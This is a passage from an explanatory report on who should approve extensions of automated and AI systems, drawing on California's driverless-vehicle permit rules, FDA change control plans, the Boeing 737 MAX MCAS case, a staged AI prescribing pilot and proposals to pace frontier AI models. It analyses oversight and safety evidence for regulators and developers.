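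Retraining should wait until someone knows what caused the drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option after investigation and warns against retraining automatically after every shift. If a broken database is filling in zeros, a model retrained on that data will learn the zeros and go wrong again once someone repairs the database. Retraining also produces a new version of the service, which weakens the evidence from the old one and may surprise callers, so the benefit has to justify these drawbacks. In the hospital admission simulation, retraining every six months raised the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further improvement.

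Retesting is often enough. When the share of trips made at dusk rises to 9 per cent, the shuttle and the streets have not changed, and the developers only need to check whether their evidence covers the evenings when the shuttles now run. If it covers only dry evenings, they can limit the shuttles to 42 km/h whenever it rains after sunset until they have tested wet ones.

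## Who may approve a step, and how large it may be

The shuttle's developers can cap its speed on wet evenings at any time, but the law where the shuttle runs determines whether they need approval to lift the cap. In California, the state must approve most extensions of a driverless vehicle's domain before they take effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of future changes to a medical device in a single decision. For most car software in the United States, the manufacturer decides for itself and must report and repair any safety defect afterwards.

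### A permit for each extension

California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which a company must first have its permit amended:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit
- a new geographic area
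- the removal of a restricted condition, such as snow or fog, that the permit names
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For each amendment, the company pays $3,275 and submits an updated safety case. It must also have driven at least 25,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads throughout the intended ODD, or 250,000 miles for heavy trucks. DMV staff have 30 business days to say whether the application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections. They can consult outside experts, and the company can't deploy the change until DMV staff approve it. Local authorities receive a list of the roads and hours but cannot refuse the amendment.

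Both of the shuttle's steps would probably have needed an amendment, since wet roads would have been a restricted condition and dusk would have changed the operating hours. A reviewer who had both safety cases might have asked about wet roads at dusk.

The mileage requirement is less demanding than it looks. By the 3/r rule, 25,000 miles without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure in about 8,300 miles. Human drivers in the United States have a reported injury about once in 1.3 million miles, so a car with ten times that rate would still have an 82 per cent chance of finishing the test without a reported injury. The requirement also sets no minimum number of miles in the new part of the domain, whereas EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD. The test can expose frequent faults, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

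Some large changes are not on the list. A company can raise the maximum speed by exactly 15 mph without an amendment. For the shuttle, that increase, from 50 to 74 km/h, would lengthen its stopping distance on a wet road from 55 m to 116 m, almost twice the distance at which its detector picks up a pedestrian. The list doesn't mention software updates either, so a company could retrain its entire driving model without an amendment if the streets and hours stayed the same. A company has to ask to remove a restriction only if it had recognised the problem and put the restriction on its permit.

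The DMV can also shrink a domain. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department may limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles drive. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it took Waymo off California's freeways. Asking for a hearing does not suspend the order. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has dealt with the cause.

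A regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate, because it would also stop the driving that goes well. The power to remove one type of road from the permit lets it act on weaker evidence and do less damage if it is wrong. Local emergency officials have a similar power on a smaller scale. They can close an area to driverless vehicles during a fire, for example, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

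### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI may want to retrain its model every few months as new data arrive. If each significant change needed its own application, patients would often be using an outdated version. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan has three parts:

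1. The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change and the specifications that the changed device must meet.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that it should consider the changes both individually and cumulatively.

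Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. The software may also make them automatically. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA treats any failure to follow the plan as a deviation, which could include missing a pass mark. A manufacturer will probably need a new application before it releases a significant change outside the plan. If it skips that step, the FDA may seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction.

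In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature with such a plan. The feature looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30-day periods of readings from the watch's optical pulse sensor. In testing, it notified 41.2 per cent of the people who had high blood pressure and sent no notification to 92.3 per cent of those who did not. It is meant for adults aged 22 and over who have not been diagnosed with high blood pressure and are not pregnant. The FDA (2025) told Apple in its clearance letter that changes consistent with the plan need no new notification. A departure from the plan needs one if it makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Apple could therefore improve the feature for its present users under the plan, but a version for pregnant women would probably need a new review.

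Outsiders can rarely see what a plan allows. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* quotes a complaint that information about cleared plans is limited. The public summary for another Apple feature, which looks for irregular heart rhythms, mentions a list of software modifications that define "the region of potential changes" and a protocol for testing them. Readers can understand the form of the plan from this summary, but they can't judge whether the region is too large.

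The FDA wants these regions to be small. Under its 2024 draft guidance for all devices, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". This limit suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee and expects to repeat, but it rules out blanket permission for a system that searches for its own extensions, like the one Weyns and Andersson propose.

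A transport regulator could use the same method for the shuttle. The plan might let the developers raise the speed cap on wet evenings by up to 2 km/h at a time, to no more than 50 km/h, whenever an improved detector's range exceeds the stopping distance by at least 5 m in 300 trials on a test track. The regulator would have to assess the trials and the margin only once.

### The developer decides

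American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. If a defect appears later, they have to report it to the federal regulator, NHTSA, and recall the vehicles, which for software often means sending an update. Most of Waymo's expansion outside California works this way, with an internal safety review instead of a state permit. Waymo also decided for itself to pause freeway driving outside California, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

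Much then depends on how well developers test their own updates. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, simulated two driver-assistance functions, one that keeps a safe distance and one that keeps the car in its lane, on seven types of vehicle. Running all 224 tests took 59 hours. To save time, the team recorded how close each test came to failing before an update, then repeated the closest ones first after it. With this method, the shuttle's developers would begin with the dry road at dusk, where the margin was 0.9 m.

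This found the failures sooner than running the tests in random order. Leaving tests out altogether saved up to 3.3 hours on average but found only 78.8 per cent of the tests that would have failed. That saving seems too small to justify the missed failures in a safety function, although it would matter more on a real car, which can have 70 to 150 control units.

Owners who decline updates make the problem worse, because the manufacturer then has many combinations of software on the road. California partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to keep a privately owned vehicle out of automated mode until its driving system and maps have the available updates.

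### Speed, independence and expertise

Developers who want to decide for themselves usually argue first that outside review takes too long. A delay does harm if the change would have made the system safer. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model has drifted and a corrected version would catch five more cases a month. A three-month review would then mean 15 more missed cases. Inside Global Tech warns that companies in California may have to allow for regulatory lead time whenever they make operational or technical changes, because an amendment brings further mileage and paperwork requirements. Approval is only one cause of delay. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe managing a change to the ODD after retraining as costly and slow in itself, and want standard procedures to make it quicker.

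The delay is also longer for companies with fewer cars. Twenty cars that each drive 150 miles a day complete the 25,000 miles California requires in a little over a week, while a start-up with one car driving at the same rate needs five and a half months. The rule may therefore do more to keep small companies out than to restrain the large ones it was meant for.

The main argument for outside approval is that the reviewer is independent. A company that has promised investors a spring launch has a reason to read an ambiguous test result generously, and a DMV reviewer does not. But the reviewer mostly sees evidence that the company chose and collected. Under a change control plan, the regulator sees even less, because it doesn't examine the results of each change before release. In return, the company has to set its pass marks before it knows the results, so it can't lower them after a bad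 test, which was the temptation with the trucks that missed heavy snow.

Developers' expertise gives them a strong claim to approve a step, since they know the system and hold its logs. A small state office can hardly match the knowledge of the hundreds of engineers who built it. Regulators can hire outside experts, as California's rules allow, or let the company's own specialists do part of the work on their behalf. American aviation relies heavily on company specialists, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risks of doing so.

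### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make.

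In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The stabiliser then had to move further to have the same effect, because air flows more slowly over the tail at low speed. The engineers also had to remove high g-force as a condition for activation, because a plane that approaches a stall slowly doesn't experience high g-forces.

| | Original design | After the extension |
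|---|---|---|
| Conditions of flight | High speed | High and low speed |
| What activated it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, with a single sensor. In the original design, a faulty reading could not activate MCAS in ordinary flight because the g-force would have been too low. After the extension, a faulty reading could activate it near the ground, and the movement it made could be about four times as large. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

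Each change had a sensible engineering reason, and anyone looking at one change alone could easily take it for a minor revision. The official reviews found that the safety assessment had not kept up with the changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. That failure also makes the control column shake and sets off several other warnings. The assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly, but the crews in the two accidents had to do so amid all those alarms.

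A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. The certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The FAA had received information about it in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the extension to low speed. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but some of its key certification engineers did not.

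The 737 MAX case shows that prior approval protects people only if the approver learns that a step has taken place. It is not an argument for leaving everything to the developer, because the aircraft needed the FAA's approval before it could carry passengers. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the certification work, which brought expertise to the process but made it somewhat less independent. In this report's terms, the domain grew, the system gained authority and a safeguard disappeared, but nobody at the FAA had to assess these three changes together.

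### Measuring from a fixed point

Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed version, instead of the one just before it, helps guard against creeping change. Suppose a company may make any change that adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk. If it measures from the previous version each time, seven changes can nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ = 1.95). If it measures from the last full assessment, a second 10 per cent increase would exceed the limit.

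California counts the 15 mph from the speed on the permit, so a company that raises its maximum speed twice by 10 mph needs an amendment for the second increase. The FDA has a comparable rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Otherwise, the baseline for each new device could include the changes made to the last one.

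The choice of baseline can affect many people. Suppose a plan for a blood-pressure feature allowed each update to lower the share of people without high blood pressure whom it correctly leaves alone by one percentage point from the previous version. If the cleared version started at 92.3 per cent, five updates could bring the share down to 87.3 per cent. Among 100,000 such people, false notifications would rise from 7,700 to 12,700. If the one-point limit were measured from the cleared version instead, false notifications could not exceed 8,700.

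A numerical limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser would have flagged the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but not the loss of the g-force condition, which was a change in kind rather than size. An approver therefore also needs a list of changes that always count as a step, however small they look, such as removing a safeguard, giving the system more authority or letting it act on a single sensor. California's list is the right kind, but it covers where and when a vehicle drives much better than what its software may do.

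### Oversight that loosens with each case

A regulator can also limit how many people a step affects before anyone has checked the results. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample.

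If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate, r, is below about 3 per cent. As before, this limit comes from solving (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. With 500 correct prescriptions, it falls to 0.6 per cent.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 | Chance of no errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Practically zero |

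The stage sizes seem reasonable for acne creams. If the error rate were 3 per cent, the physicians would probably notice within the first 100 patients. If they didn't, about 12 of the next 400 would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it, and most of those 12 would end up with a rash or a cream that doesn't work. The same sizes would be far too small for a drug that can kill. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a fatal mistake, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500.

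The calculation assumes that the first patients resemble the later ones. If only five of the 100 have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, five correct prescriptions show only that the error rate for such patients is below 45 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the physicians catch the errors, which is less certain if they see the AI's choice before making their own. The count applies to one version of the software, so if the company retrains the model after the 90th patient, it should restart the count or show why the earlier cases still count.

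The weekly samples are the weakest check. If physicians look at 20 prescriptions a week and 1 per cent are wrong, they have an 18 per cent chance of finding an error in any week and will wait five weeks on average for the first. That may be enough to notice a slow decline, but a bad update could reach many patients in the meantime. It would be safer to return to full review for the first 100 patients or so after each significant update.

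### Spacing out general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, some people want to control the time between steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it claims to restrain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that another of Anthropic's measures, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, would postpone dangerous capabilities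 by a median of only two to three days. The proposal also has the same weakness as Boeing's revisions, since a company could release several slightly stronger models, none "much stronger" than the last. Measuring from the last model that outsiders fully evaluated would close this gap. A wait also produces no evidence by itself, so its value depends on which tests people run during those 60 to 90 days and whether a bad result can stop the next step.

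### Evidence that would favour one arrangement

The best argument for approving each extension separately would be a record of serious faults that reviewers found and developers had missed. The DMV could publish how many applications led to a change in the vehicle or its domain, rather than just a request for a missing form. If reviewers found such a fault in one application in ten, a three-month wait would be easy to defend. If they found none in a hundred, California could approve routine extensions, such as another suburb with similar streets, in advance as part of a plan.

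Comparing states would also help show whether permits reduce problems after an extension, because Waymo runs much the same system in places with and without a permit requirement. If problems were equally common in both, the permit would be adding little. The comparison is imperfect because when Californian reviewers find a fault, Waymo may correct it everywhere. The new rules are also only months old, and Waymo opened its freeway service to the public before they existed.

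Researchers would want to know whether devices that change under a change control plan get worse or are recalled more often than devices that went through a new review for every significant change. To find out, they would need the FDA and manufacturers to publish what each plan allows and which changes the manufacturer has made. If manufacturers often deviate from their plans, that would suggest they can't predict their changes well enough for such plans to work.

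Leaving the decision to the developer works best where faults show quickly and do limited harm before someone corrects them. A patient who gets a rash from a cream can stop using it the same day. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for responding to the fault and began working on a software fix, but the planes kept flying, and a second one crashed 132 days after the first. For a step that could kill many people at once, a developer who wants to proceed without outside approval should have to show that a warning would come before anyone died.
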